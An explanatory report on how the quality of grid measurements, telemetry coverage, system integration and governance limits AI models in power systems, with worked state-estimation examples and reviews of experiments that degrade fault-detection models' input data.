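# Infrastructure readiness as a precondition for deploying AI models in energy systems

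## How grids are measured and where AI models fit in

Infrastructure readiness, in the field of AI for energy systems, is the degree to which measurements, records, connected systems and the rules for managing them are good enough for a given AI use. Electricity companies use AI models to forecast demand, find failing equipment and advise the people who run the grid. The models take their data from meters, communication links, equipment records and control-room software, most of which is older than the models and was built for other purposes. People disagree about how much of this infrastructure a company must fix before it can rely on an AI model. The answer affects safety as well as cost, because a grid failure can leave millions of people without power.

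AI in this setting mostly means machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past data. Grids have long used two other kinds of software. Conventional engineering models compute flows and voltages from the equations of electric circuits. Rule-based programs apply thresholds that a person wrote, such as an alarm when a line passes 95% of its rating. Regulators do not always distinguish between all three. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade outlet's reporting, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations. The commission defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for human-defined objectives, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Taken literally,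 this covers control-room programs from the 1970s that contain no machine learning. The difference matters for the evidence because a conventional program and a machine-learned model can respond quite differently to the same bad data.

### Keeping a grid in balance

A schematic in the Department of Energy's *Transforming the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) divides the US power system into bulk generation, long-distance, high-voltage transmission, local distribution, and end use. Grids store little electricity compared with what they deliver, so generators have to produce it almost at the moment customers use it.

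Frequency is the most direct sign of whether they are succeeding. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US bulk grid, describes several layers of defence. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines slows any change in the first instants. Governors, which sense a generator's shaft speed, then adjust its power within a fraction of a second. Next, a central program called automatic generation control adjusts many plants together. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest.

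Besides balancing supply and demand, grid operators must keep power flows and voltages within safe limits. Lines and transformers overheat if they carry too much, low voltage can spread into a collapse, and high voltage can cause dangerous arcs. Electricity spreads over every available path rather than following one that operators choose, so when a line fails, its load shifts to others at once. Operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid can always lose its most important line or generator without overloading or destabilising what remains. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand another. Because the criterion concerns failures that have not happened, operators can check it only by calculation, starting from measurements of the grid.

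The utility that owns the wires and bills customers often does not run the wider grid. FERC staff count about 101 balancing authorities in the United States, each of which matches generation to demand in its own area, and about 174 transmission operators, which look after the high-voltage lines in their areas. Reliability coordinators oversee whole regions and have the final say over both. There are 13 in the eastern grid, two in the western and one in Texas. Distribution providers run the local wires. One organisation may hold several of these roles.

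The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the system operator for 90% of the state's electricity demand, manages about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Other companies own those units and the instruments on them. An operator's AI model may therefore depend on measurements from instruments that the operator has no power to repair.

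### One measurement, from sensor to decision

At a substation, instrument transformers scale a transmission line's voltage and current down to levels that electronics can handle. If a technician has wired one of them backwards, a line carrying 400 megawatts toward a city is measured as carrying 400 megawatts away from it.

A remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer in the substation, turns the signal into a number and sends it to the control centre. Measurements and switch positions that equipment sends automatically in this way are called telemetry. If the unit freezes or the communication link drops, some systems keep displaying the last value they received, so the screen still shows 400 while the real flow climbs to 520.

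At the control centre, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects telemetry every few seconds and also sends commands back to the equipment. It stores each reading under a name, applies a scaling factor and flags the value as good, old or suspect. Engineers enter the names and factors by hand or import them from a spreadsheet, usually when equipment goes into service. One wrong entry can assign a reading to the neighbouring line or turn 400 into 40.

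The number then enters the energy management system (EMS), the software operators use to monitor and run a transmission grid. There, state estimation combines the reading with many others and a model of the network, and uses a statistical fit to compute the most likely voltages and flows across the grid. The readings overlap, so this step often exposes the frozen 400, because the measured power entering the substation no longer equals the measured power leaving it. But state estimation also needs the right topology, meaning which lines and devices are connected to which at that moment. If a breaker has opened and its status signal never arrived, the program fits good readings to the wrong network or reaches no solution. Contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator to check the N-1 criterion, starts from the estimated state, so any error in that state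 carries over into its results.

These tools do fail in ordinary operation. In *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards, reviewed 220 events that companies had reported over the three years. In 103 of them, the control room lost state estimation or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and no event led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. NERC had analysed the causes of 203 cases and attributed 67 to management and organisation, the largest category, which includes poor planning and poor control of changes. Annual reports fell from 88 to 58, but a rule that took effect in 2019 had apparently led companies to stop reporting partial failures. All of these functions are conventional software. An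 AI model fed by them would have lost its inputs during the same outages, and someone would have had to detect the loss.

An AI model can take its input from several points in the chain. A model that uses the estimated state benefits from the cross-checks in that step but receives no input when the step fails. A model that uses raw SCADA values, or the archive where the utility stores them, keeps running but receives the frozen 400 unchecked unless its developers built their own check. Many machine-learned models return an answer for any input in the right format. If the model forecasts the city's demand for the next hour from the frozen value, the result will probably be too low but look plausible. A model can also be wrong when its input data are correct. Behind-the-meter generation, such as rooftop solar, may have grown since its developers trained it, so that the same weather now goes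 with a different demand on the grid. This difference between training data and live data is called distribution shift.

An operator usually makes the final decision, weighing the forecast against experience and the other displays before ordering a plant to start, rerouting power or doing nothing. Operators can trust bad output, or ignore good output after too many false alarms. When nobody can trust the model, a fallback method or person takes over, but this works only if the older tools still run and the staff still practise with them.

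SCADA is one of several sources that an AI model may draw on, and they differ enormously in speed.

| Source | What it records | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA telemetry | Flows, voltages and switch positions at substations and power plants | Every 2 to 10 seconds |
| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | Voltage and current with precise time stamps | 30 or 60 times a second in North America |
| Smart meter | Energy use at a customer's premises, sometimes voltage | One value per 15 to 60 minutes, often delivered hours later |
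| Geographic equipment records | Where poles, wires and transformers are, and which customers they serve | No fixed rate; staff update them after field work |

PMUs can capture a swing in power that begins and ends between two SCADA readings. Smart meters cover the local streets where many utilities have little SCADA, though their data usually arrive too late for real-time use. The geographic records link these measurements to specific parts of the grid. If they assign a customer to the wrong transformer, a model that adds up the load on that transformer will be wrong even if every meter is accurate.

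### What AI does on grids in 2026

Researchers were already testing neural networks for load forecasting in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024). This review for the US Department of Energy covers eight areas of research, including fault detection, state estimation, maintenance, contingency analysis and forecasting, but far fewer have come into daily use.

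Utility Dive lists load and weather forecasting first among the jobs for which utilities already use deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how full the batteries on its grid will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw. It updates these forecasts hourly, for horizons from two hours to a week.

Utilities also use AI for inspection and maintenance. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems early and to improve its inspections and maps. The New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to manage vegetation near its lines. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also lists outage modelling and customer service as growing uses.

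In fault detection, the relays that disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second use conventional logic and local measurements. AI can help with slower work, such as predicting outages or sorting through suspicious data afterwards. State estimation in control rooms is also still largely conventional, and machine-learned versions are mostly still being researched.

Whether AI is used for control depends on what is being controlled. Utilities already use deep learning in demand response (paying or prompting customers to shift their consumption) and to coordinate small batteries and solar panels. Governors, generation control programs and human operators still control the transmission grid. In August 2025 ERCOT listed machine learning for real-time optimisation as a potential use, and it described large language models as a possible source of advice for operators in an emergency.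 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This research funding suggests that such tools are not yet routine.

AI has advanced furthest in tasks where there is time for a person or a later measurement to catch a mistake. A day-ahead forecast can be checked against measurements within a day, whereas a switching command takes effect immediately.

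### Four parts of readiness and three versions of the claim

Readiness can be divided into four parts, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. Data quality is whether the values are right. Bad data are measurements that are missing, stale, mislabelled or wrong by more than normal noise. Telemetry coverage is whether instruments exist where a model needs them and report often enough. Engineers call a grid observable when the available measurements are enough to determine the state of the whole grid. Integration is whether data can get from one system to another in time, with matching names and clocks. Governance covers who may change a record, who approves a model, who watches its performance and who can switch it off. The New York order bears mainly on governance. Besides the inventory, it requires utilities to disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission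 will compare with common governance frameworks.

ERCOT shows how unevenly data collection, data access and the use of AI can develop. It archives meter, SCADA and PMU data in bulk, so its coverage is good for many purposes. Yet in 2025 it described much of its data as "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access", with databases on separate systems and departments struggling to get one another's records. It was running machine-learned forecasts despite these problems, and called fixing them its top priority.

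That combination is a problem for the strictest version of the claim that readiness is a precondition, which says a company should close its gaps before it deploys any AI. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) presents a view close to this from Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, who says AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. Siemens Energy sells plant control systems, so it has a commercial interest in companies doing this work first. The view has merit because nobody can tell in advance which gap will matter. But equipment and customers change every week, so a company that waited for complete records would never deploy AI.

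A more flexible version ties the requirement to the use and to the harm an error could do. A poor forecast of next week's demand costs money and leaves time for correction, while a wrong command to a breaker can injure a line worker. ERCOT reasons this way about security, saying that data nobody considered sensitive may need more protection and redundancy once critical operational decisions depend on it. This approach is hard to apply because uses change gradually. A forecast that began as advice can become the basis for everyone's plans without anybody deciding to raise the standard for its inputs.

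Others would deploy AI early, partly because it can help close the gaps. ERCOT, for example, found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to the program that decides which plants run. Its rule-based checks were slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months, so it began developing a partly machine-learned tool to find them sooner. It has also proposed training models on the normal pattern of each telemetry source to flag readings that do not fit. Consolidated Edison's use of AI for mapping can also help, since better maps mean better equipment records. But tools that flag abnormal readings learn what is normal from the same flawed data. They could easily miss a sensor that a technician wired backwards during installation, because every reading from that sensor in the training data is backwards too.

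## Why a model depends on its measurements

Whether anyone can detect a backwards or frozen sensor depends on the grid's other measurements. State estimation shows why most clearly, because its mathematics defines when a set of readings is enough to determine the grid's state and when it is enough to reveal a wrong reading. The limits of this conventional method also apply to learned models, because those limits come from the readings and records, whatever software processes them.

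### From readings to a state

In the 1960s, substation staff read their meters by hand and phoned the numbers to a control centre, where engineers tried to solve the circuit equations for the voltages across the grid. Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids*, recount that these equations never had an exact solution. The readings came from slightly different moments, the instruments were imprecise and the circuit model was only approximate. The engineer Fred Schweppe and others proposed looking instead for the state that fits the readings best, and control rooms still use much the same method. It starts from the measurement model:

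z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state, which is the voltage at every bus (a point where lines meet, such as a substation). An alternating voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which is its timing relative to the voltage elsewhere. The function h gives the readings that perfect meters would show if the grid were in state x, and e is the error. Specifying h requires the topology and the electrical properties of every line, so the calculation depends on equipment records as well as meter readings.

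The weighted least-squares estimate is the state x that minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i. A meter with half the error of another counts four times as much. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this is also the most likely state, but a frozen meter violates that assumption badly. Because flows depend on voltages in a nonlinear way, the software begins with a guess, replaces h with a straight-line approximation, solves, and repeats. From a poor first guess it can settle on a wrong answer or never settle at all.

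The readings must first be sufficient to determine the state. Near a given state, h behaves like a matrix H with one row for each reading and one column for each unknown. The grid is observable if H has full column rank, which means that every possible change in the state would alter at least one reading. A grid of n buses has n voltage magnitudes and n angles, but shifting all the angles by the same amount doesn't change what ordinary power and voltage meters record. The required rank is therefore 2n − 1, as *Spectral Initialization and Certification for Power System Angle Estimation* (2026) states. A grid can pass this test narrowly, so the paper also uses an observability margin to measure how strongly the condition holds. Meters fail, messages arrive late and operators switch lines, so software has to repeat the check while the grid is running.

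### Three buses and a stuck meter

Take three buses joined in a triangle by three lines, each with a reactance (opposition to alternating current) of 0.1. These are the normalised units that power engineers use. If one unit of power stands for 100 megawatts, a flow of 0.5 is 50 megawatts. A standard simplification called the DC model neglects resistance, treats angle differences as small and sets every voltage magnitude to 1. The flow on a line is then the difference between the angles at its ends divided by its reactance:

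P12 = (θ1 − θ2) / 0.1
P13 = (θ1 − θ3) / 0.1
P23 = (θ2 − θ3) / 0.1

Setting θ1 to zero as the reference leaves two unknowns, θ2 and θ3. Suppose their true values are −0.02 and −0.05, so that the true flows are P12 = 0.2, P13 = 0.5 and P23 = 0.3. Bus 1 supplies 0.7, bus 2 supplies 0.1 and the customers at bus 3 use 0.8. Line 1-3 has a limit of 0.4, so it is overloaded and an operator should act.

Because the reactances are equal, P12 + P23 = P13 in every possible state. This equation is the grid's only redundancy, because there are three meters for two unknowns.

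Suppose the meter on line 1-3 sticks at 0.2, a value from earlier in the day. The two sides of the equation then differ by 0.3, and least squares with equal weights spreads that difference evenly over the three meters.

| Line | True flow | Meter reading | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1-3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2-3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

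The estimate for line 1-3 is closer to the true value than the meter reading is, but it is still well below the limit. Contingency analysis, or an AI model that takes the estimated state as its input, would therefore start from a state that shows no overload. The estimates for the two lines with working meters are now also wrong.

The residuals, which are the readings minus the estimates, do give a warning. Suppose each meter normally errs by about 0.01. Dividing each residual by 0.01, squaring the results and adding them gives J = 300. With good data, J follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Here there is one degree of freedom, so J should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Real grids have many more degrees of freedom. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, part of the documentation for its utility software, gives an example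 with 500, where the data fail the test if J exceeds about 553.

Finding the culprit takes another step. The usual method divides each residual by its own expected spread, √Ωᵢᵢ. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the matrix as

Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

where R holds the variances of the meter errors. If the largest of these normalised residuals exceeds a threshold, which *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) sets at 3, the software removes or corrects that reading and estimates again. In the triangle, all three normalised residuals equal 17.3, so none is the largest.

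Any of the three readings could be the false one, and the inferred state of the grid depends on which one the operator discards. If the operator discards the reading from line 1-3, the other two imply a flow of 0.5 there and an overload. If the operator discards the reading from line 2-3, that line appears to carry nothing and line 1-3 carries a safe 0.2. Discarding the reading from line 1-2 implies that power is flowing backwards on that line, from bus 2 to bus 1, and that there is no overload. Fusco (2014), in *General bad data identification and estimation*, calls such groups of readings critical sets. Their normalised residuals are equal or nearly equal, so nobody can use them to identify the bad reading.

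If line 2-3 had no meter, there would not even be an alarm, because the readings of 0.2 and 0.2 would fit perfectly with zero flow on that line and both residuals would be zero. Giannakis and colleagues call a measurement critical if losing it would make the grid unobservable. The residual of a critical measurement is always zero, whatever the meter reads, so operators have to trust it. As a result, a utility could see the fewest bad-data alarms in the areas where its instruments are sparsest.

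Adding a meter that correctly reads the load at bus 3 as 0.8 solves the problem. Least squares still gets the flow on line 1-3 wrong, at 0.4, but that line's reading now has the largest normalised residual, at 24.5, compared with 17.3 for both line 1-2 and the load and zero for line 2-3. The software removes the reading with the largest residual, estimates again and recovers the true flow of 0.5. A second meter on line 1-2 would have helped less, because it would have ruled out an error on line 1-2 but left the other two lines with equal residuals. *Assessing strengths and weaknesses of measurement sets for state estimation* (2017) judges redundancy by the type and location of measurements as well as their number, and calls it the main determinant of how well state estimation performs.

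Errors that are consistent with the network equations leave no residual, so they pass the test however large they are.

### A wrong record that looks like a bad meter

Suppose all three meters work, but line 2-3 is open and the control centre still has it recorded as closed, perhaps because a breaker's status signal never arrived. The meters correctly read 0.2, 0.5 and 0. The estimator still imposes P12 + P23 = P13, which no longer applies, and the readings again violate it by 0.3. The resulting estimates are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. They show a flow of 0.1 on the disconnected line 2-3, and they show line 1-3 at its limit when it is actually 25% over.

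Every line again has a residual of 0.1 in size and a normalised residual of 17.3. The zero reading on line 2-3 suggests an open line, but a dead meter would also show zero. If software treated this as a meter fault, it would discard a correct reading and keep the wrong record. A meter for the net power at bus 2 would show which is true, because the bus would draw 0.2 from the grid if the line were open and supply 0.1 if it were closed. Giannakis and colleagues write that large residuals can reveal topology errors in general, but that these errors are "not easily identifiable". One such error left a state estimator without a usable solution on the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout in North America.

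A wrong line parameter can have the same effect as a stuck meter. The readings in the stuck-meter case, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, would be consistent if the reactance of line 1-3 were actually 0.25 and had been entered as 0.1. Zhu and Abur developed a way to identify such errors from the results of ordinary least squares, even when some measurements are also bad. The triangle, though, has only one spare equation, which is not enough to tell a wrong parameter from a bad measurement.

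One way to handle wrong switch positions is to treat them as readings that may be false. The thesis *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) does this by checking that an open switch carries no current and a closed one has almost no voltage across it. It also replaces squared errors with absolute errors. Squaring gives a large error much more weight, so least squares favors many small errors over one large one, as in the table above. Absolute errors remove that bias, and the method tends to assign the error to a few readings and leave the rest unchanged.

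The thesis tested this estimator on a simulated network of eight substations and 49 switches, with two wrong switch positions and one bad meter. The estimator located all three errors and kept its voltage estimates accurate. Least squares could not identify all the wrong switch positions and raised false alarms at many buses. The estimator's advantage over least squares shrank as the number of wrong positions grew, with errors in its estimates appearing first around the wrong switches. Some wrong positions remained undetectable because real substations have redundant equipment and different switch settings can have the same electrical effect.

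The better method still needs spare measurements. With three meters in the triangle, every explanation of the stuck reading gives the same total absolute error, 0.3, so the method cannot identify the right one. Adding the fourth meter lets it find the true flow of 0.5 on the first attempt.

### Filling the gap from history

With line 2-3 closed again, the record corrected, and the meters on lines 1-3 and 2-3 removed, the only reading left is P12 = 0.2. H now has a single row, so its rank is one, but there are two unknowns. The angle at bus 3 could be anything. Each value gives a different flow on line 1-3, and all of them fit the reading exactly.

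Distribution networks typically have too few sensors to be observable. Mestav, Luengo-Rozas and Tong (2018) point out in *Bayesian State Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems via Deep Learning* that a small fitting error then no longer implies a small error in the estimate. Engineers have long coped by adding pseudo-measurements, which are forecasts or historical values entered as if a meter had reported them, usually with a large standard deviation (σ).

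A learned estimator instead approximates the conditional mean, E[x|z], which is the average of all the states that could have produced the readings z, weighted by how often each occurred with those readings in the past. The conditional mean minimises the expected squared gap between the estimate and the true state, whereas least squares minimises the gap between the readings and the circuit model. It exists however few readings there are. Azimian, Sen Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Time Synchronized State Estimation for Incompletely Observed Distribution Systems Using Deep Learning*, explain that such an estimator does not need h when it runs, and so bypasses the observability requirement.

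In Mestav and colleagues' version, smart-meter data supply the range of household demand and solar output at each bus. The program draws random combinations from these ranges and solves the circuit equations for each one. It computes what the few available meters would have shown, adds noise, and trains a neural network to estimate the voltages from those readings. The team simulated a network of 85 buses, with current meters on a fifth of the lines and one power meter where the network joins the main grid. Without bad data, the average squared error was about 90 times lower than with either of two pseudo-measurement methods. The training data came from the summer of 2015 and the test data from the summer of 2016, so the estimator worked despite an ordinary year's change in demand.

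That is a strong result for a network that is unobservable under classical theory. But the method still depends on the circuit equations, which it uses in training instead of in the control room. If the equipment records show a line as closed when it is open, every training example describes the wrong network. Mestav and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator adapts less well to line and generator outages.

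In the triangle, the estimator fills in the missing information from patterns in its training data. Suppose that throughout the training period, the load at bus 3 was 0.4, and a flow of 0.2 on line 1-2 always occurred with a flow of 0.3 on line 1-3. Given a reading of 0.2 on line 1-2, the estimator returns 0.3 for line 1-3. This estimate is correct as long as the pattern holds, even though line 1-3 has no meter.

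Then a factory opens at bus 3 and adds 0.4 to the load, and the power plants at buses 1 and 2 each supply half of the increase. By symmetry, the flow between those two buses stays the same, so the surviving meter still reads 0.2. The flow on line 1-3 rises to 0.5, but the estimator still returns 0.3.

Least squares gave the same wrong answer when the meter stuck, but in that case the residuals showed that something was wrong, and here they do not. Entering the old load of 0.4 for bus 3 as a pseudo-measurement also produces 0.3, so any method, learned or conventional, that uses history in place of a meter has this weakness. An engineer who enters a pseudo-measurement knows it is a guess, however, while a neural network returns measured and inferred flows in the same format unless its developers add a label.

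### Missing data and distribution shift

The missing meters and the new factory are separate problems. When data are missing, part of z is absent, but the remaining readings relate to the state as they did before. The best estimate then averages over the values the missing readings might have had. This makes the estimate less precise, but by an amount that developers can work out in advance from the training data.

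Distribution shift is a change since training in p(x, z), the probability of a state and a set of readings occurring together. It can happen even when every meter works. Sometimes the readings are unfamiliar, for example if line 1-2 carries 0.6 after years below 0.4, and software can detect this by comparing them with the training data. In other cases, such as the factory, the readings look ordinary but the states behind them have changed, and inspecting the readings cannot reveal this.

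Distribution shift is more dangerous when data are missing. A working meter on line 1-3 would show the new flow directly, so the factory would hardly matter, but without the meter the estimate is based entirely on past data. A utility with good telemetry can therefore let its grid change more before it has to retrain a model, while one that uses AI to make up for missing sensors has to watch for change much more closely.

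Checks on a learned estimator's inputs often depend on historical data too. Mestav and colleagues compare each reading with its mean and spread in the training data before estimation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of good readings fail, and replace readings that fail with the historical mean. In one simulation, each reading had a 30% chance of being bad, with ten times the normal noise. The check caught 84% of the bad readings, while residual tests on the pseudo-measurement methods caught 42% to 43%. Filtering brought the estimator's error almost back to its level with clean data.

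The bad readings in that simulation were random noise, but a real change in the grid also appears abnormal in such a check. If the meter were put back on line 1-3 after years of flows near 0.3 and correctly read 0.5, a narrow enough threshold would reject the reading, and the software would replace it with 0.3.

### What more data and larger models cannot recover

Take any estimator f that computes its answer from the readings alone. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

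E‖x − f(z)‖² = E‖x − E[x|z]‖² + E‖E[x|z] − f(z)‖²

The last term is the distance between the estimator and the conditional mean. More training data and a larger network can shrink it towards zero. The term before it is the spread of the true states among cases with identical readings. f does not appear in it, so improving f cannot reduce it. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which tests a neural estimator on a US utility's grid, also gives this conditional variance as the smallest error any estimator can reach.

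Suppose the factory had been there all along and ran half the time. When line 1-2 read 0.2, the records would show 0.3 on line 1-3 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The conditional mean is 0.4, a flow that never occurred and that equals the line's limit. With another ten years of records, the model could estimate that average more precisely, but the operator still would not know whether the line is overloaded now. The operator could find out from the factory's shift schedule or from a meter, because either adds information that the model's inputs lack.

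How well historical data can replace missing measurements varies from grid to grid. Jacquod, Pagnier and Gauthier (2026), in *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids*, used 20 synthetic years of hourly values for models of the Swiss, Spanish and German transmission grids. They removed the largest loads and inferred them from the remaining ones by linear regression. With one load missing from the Swiss grid, the error kept falling as they added training data, and reached 1% of the load's normal variation at about 110,000 samples. With five or ten missing, the results were poor and more data did not improve them.

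The Spanish and German models did far better, and the regression could fill in hundreds of missing loads. For the five largest loads, the errors were below a ten-millionth of normal variation. Such small errors probably reflect how regular the synthetic data are more than how real customers behave.

When Jacquod and colleagues removed only the largest generator from the German data, the regression did little better than guessing. Loads tend to rise and fall together, but a power plant's output also depends on its owner's contracts, market prices and instructions from the grid operator, none of which were among the inputs. A more flexible model than linear regression might have recovered somewhat more, though it would still have lacked this information.

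Physical constraints can narrow the range of possible flows without historical data. With the single reading of 0.2 in the triangle, the circuit equations still require the flow on line 1-3 to exceed the flow on line 2-3 by 0.2. If bus 3 has no generation and its transformer can carry at most 1.0, the flow on line 1-3 must lie between 0.1 and 0.6. That range is wide, but it is correct both before and after the factory opens, and it shows the operator that an overload is possible. Constraints cannot identify the true value within the range, and they are only as reliable as the topology and equipment records used to derive them.

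Redundancy adds new information, and it can come from a second system as well as from single meters. *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (Silva Saravia, 2022) describes how American Electric Power, a large US utility, installed an additional estimator that runs on data from phasor measurement units (PMUs). It extends PMU-based monitoring to substations without PMUs and backs up the traditional energy management system. A disagreement between two estimators that use different instruments is a useful warning, but mistakes in a topology record they share will affect both.

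Uncertainty estimates are useful when the spread was already in the training data. For the factory that runs half the time, a good model would return 0.4 plus or minus 0.1, and an operator could keep a safety margin or send someone to check. The records contained no such spread for the factory that opened after training, so a model calibrated on them would return 0.3 with almost no uncertainty while the line carried 0.5. The utility would have known about that factory, since its own staff had to approve and build the connection, but someone needed to tell the people who maintain the model.

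## Experiments that degrade a model's data on purpose

Theory shows that too few readings limit what any model can do, but researchers need experiments to measure how much accuracy is lost on a given task. They take a model that works on clean data, remove or corrupt some of its inputs, and score it again. Because they cause the damage themselves, they know which readings are wrong and what the right answer is, while a utility investigating a real failure often knows neither.

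### Removing sensors from a simulated grid

Much of this work concerns faults, the short circuits that relays have to cut off. Researchers are testing whether a machine-learning model that collects readings from many relays could take over some of the work of the relays' conventional logic.

Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, tested such models on 9,022 simulated faults on a small grid with four lines. A relay at each end of every line records the voltage and current of the three conductors, called phases, that carry the power. The eight relays together provide 48 channels of data. The team removed all the voltage data, all the current data, one phase, single relays or whole substations. It also lowered the sampling rate and introduced brief gaps in the data.

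The models had to name the type of fault, which depends on the phases involved (fault classification), and estimate where on the line it was (fault location). The F1 score for classification combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The team gave the location error as a percentage of the line's length.

The classification score stayed near 0.99 whether the model lost all current data or all voltage data. Losing a single phase, only a third of the channels, lowered it to between 0.85 and 0.87, probably because the fault types are defined by which phases are involved. Without data from phase A, a fault between phase B and the ground looks much like one that also involves phase A.

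Fault location was far more sensitive to missing data. The average error rose from 7.8% of the line's length to 13.4% without voltage and 20.6% without current. On a 50-kilometre line, those errors are about 4, 7 and 10 kilometres. If faults occur evenly along a line, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 25%, so the model without current data did only modestly better than no model. Conventional relays estimate distance by dividing voltage by current, because the result grows with the length of line between the relay and the fault. A learned model probably has to find a similar relation, and it cannot do so properly with only one of the two quantities. Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds, one cycle of 50-hertz power, had little effect.

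The same research group had earlier tested a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 4,000 faults in the same grid layout (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection*). Removing one phase made almost no difference, because every fault in the data involved all three phases and the other two showed the same thing. A sensor's apparent importance therefore depends partly on which faults the researchers chose to simulate.

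Detecting a fault took very little data, and the score stayed at 0.999 even at a fiftieth of the original sampling rate. Identifying the faulted line was harder, and that score fell from 0.997 to 0.900 without data from the middle substation, where all four lines meet. A 45-millisecond gap in a 50-millisecond window lowered it to 0.314, not far above random guessing among the four lines.

One result in this earlier study looks doubtful. According to the paper, the score for identifying the faulted line fell to 0.443 without voltage data but stayed at 0.998 without current data. The four lines form two parallel pairs, and both lines in a pair run between the same two substations, so the relays at their ends measure the same voltages and only the currents differ. A model with voltage data alone could narrow the fault down to a pair and then guess, which would give a score near 0.5, and more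 training could not raise it to 0.998. The two labels may be reversed, in which case current data matter most in both studies.

### Whether the model was retrained

How to interpret these numbers depends on whether the researchers retrained their models after each removal, which neither paper states. They seem to have retrained them in the tests with lower sampling rates. A 50-millisecond window holds 1,000 values per channel at 20,000 samples a second, but only 20 at 400 samples a second. A random forest trained on 1,000 values per channel cannot accept 20 unless somebody fills in the rest.

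Suppose a model estimates the flow on line 1-3 of the three-bus triangle from the three line meters, which are equally accurate. It will learn to add two-thirds of that line's own reading to one-third of the sum of the other two. With the true flows of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, this gives the correct 0.5. If the meter on line 1-3 then fails and sends zeros, the model returns 0.17, well below the line's limit of 0.4. A model retrained without that meter would learn to add the other two readings and would return 0.5. The remaining meters therefore provide enough information, and the first model is wrong because it still gives most of its weight to the failed meter.

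A test with retraining therefore helps a utility plan, for example when deciding whether it can do without voltage sensors at some of its substations. A test without retraining shows what happens if the sensors fail while the model is running. If Oelhaf and colleagues retrained, the F1 score of 0.99 without current measurements means that voltage carries enough information to classify faults, but not that a model already in service would keep working if it lost those measurements. The location error of 20.6% would also be close to the best that kind of model could do without current measurements, and the error after a sudden sensor failure would probably be larger.

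The following year, the group answered the second question in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026). They trained two models on clean data from the same 9,022 faults and then tested them on corrupted data. One was a small neural network, and the other used gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. To corrupt the data, they added noise, shifted the relays' clocks and imitated saturation, which happens when a fault current is too large for an instrument transformer to reproduce. They imitated saturation by clipping the current signal at a fraction of its peak.

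| Test data | Location error, neural network | Location error, boosting | Classification F1, neural network | Classification F1, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.2% | 14.8% | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Noise at a tenth of the signal's power | 12.6% | 15.8% | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Clocks off by 4 samples (0.6 milliseconds) | 15.1% | 15.3% | 0.983 | 0.682 |
| Current clipped at 50% of its peak | 15.9% | 17.4% | 0.982 | 0.682 |
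| Current clipped at 30% of its peak | 24.4% | 20.6% | 0.959 | 0.534 |

The clean location error is higher than the 7.8% in the earlier study because the team did not tune these models for performance.

On clean data the neural network was clearly better than boosting at locating faults, but under severe clipping it did worse than boosting and about as badly as always answering "the middle". A utility that chose between them on clean accuracy would have picked the model that did worse under severe clipping. At the milder clipping level, the network's location error grew by 5.7 percentage points and that of boosting by only 2.7, yet the network was still more accurate. A buyer therefore needs to know both how much a model's error grows and how large it becomes. For classification, boosting was the more fragile model and collapsed under noise that barely affected the neural network.

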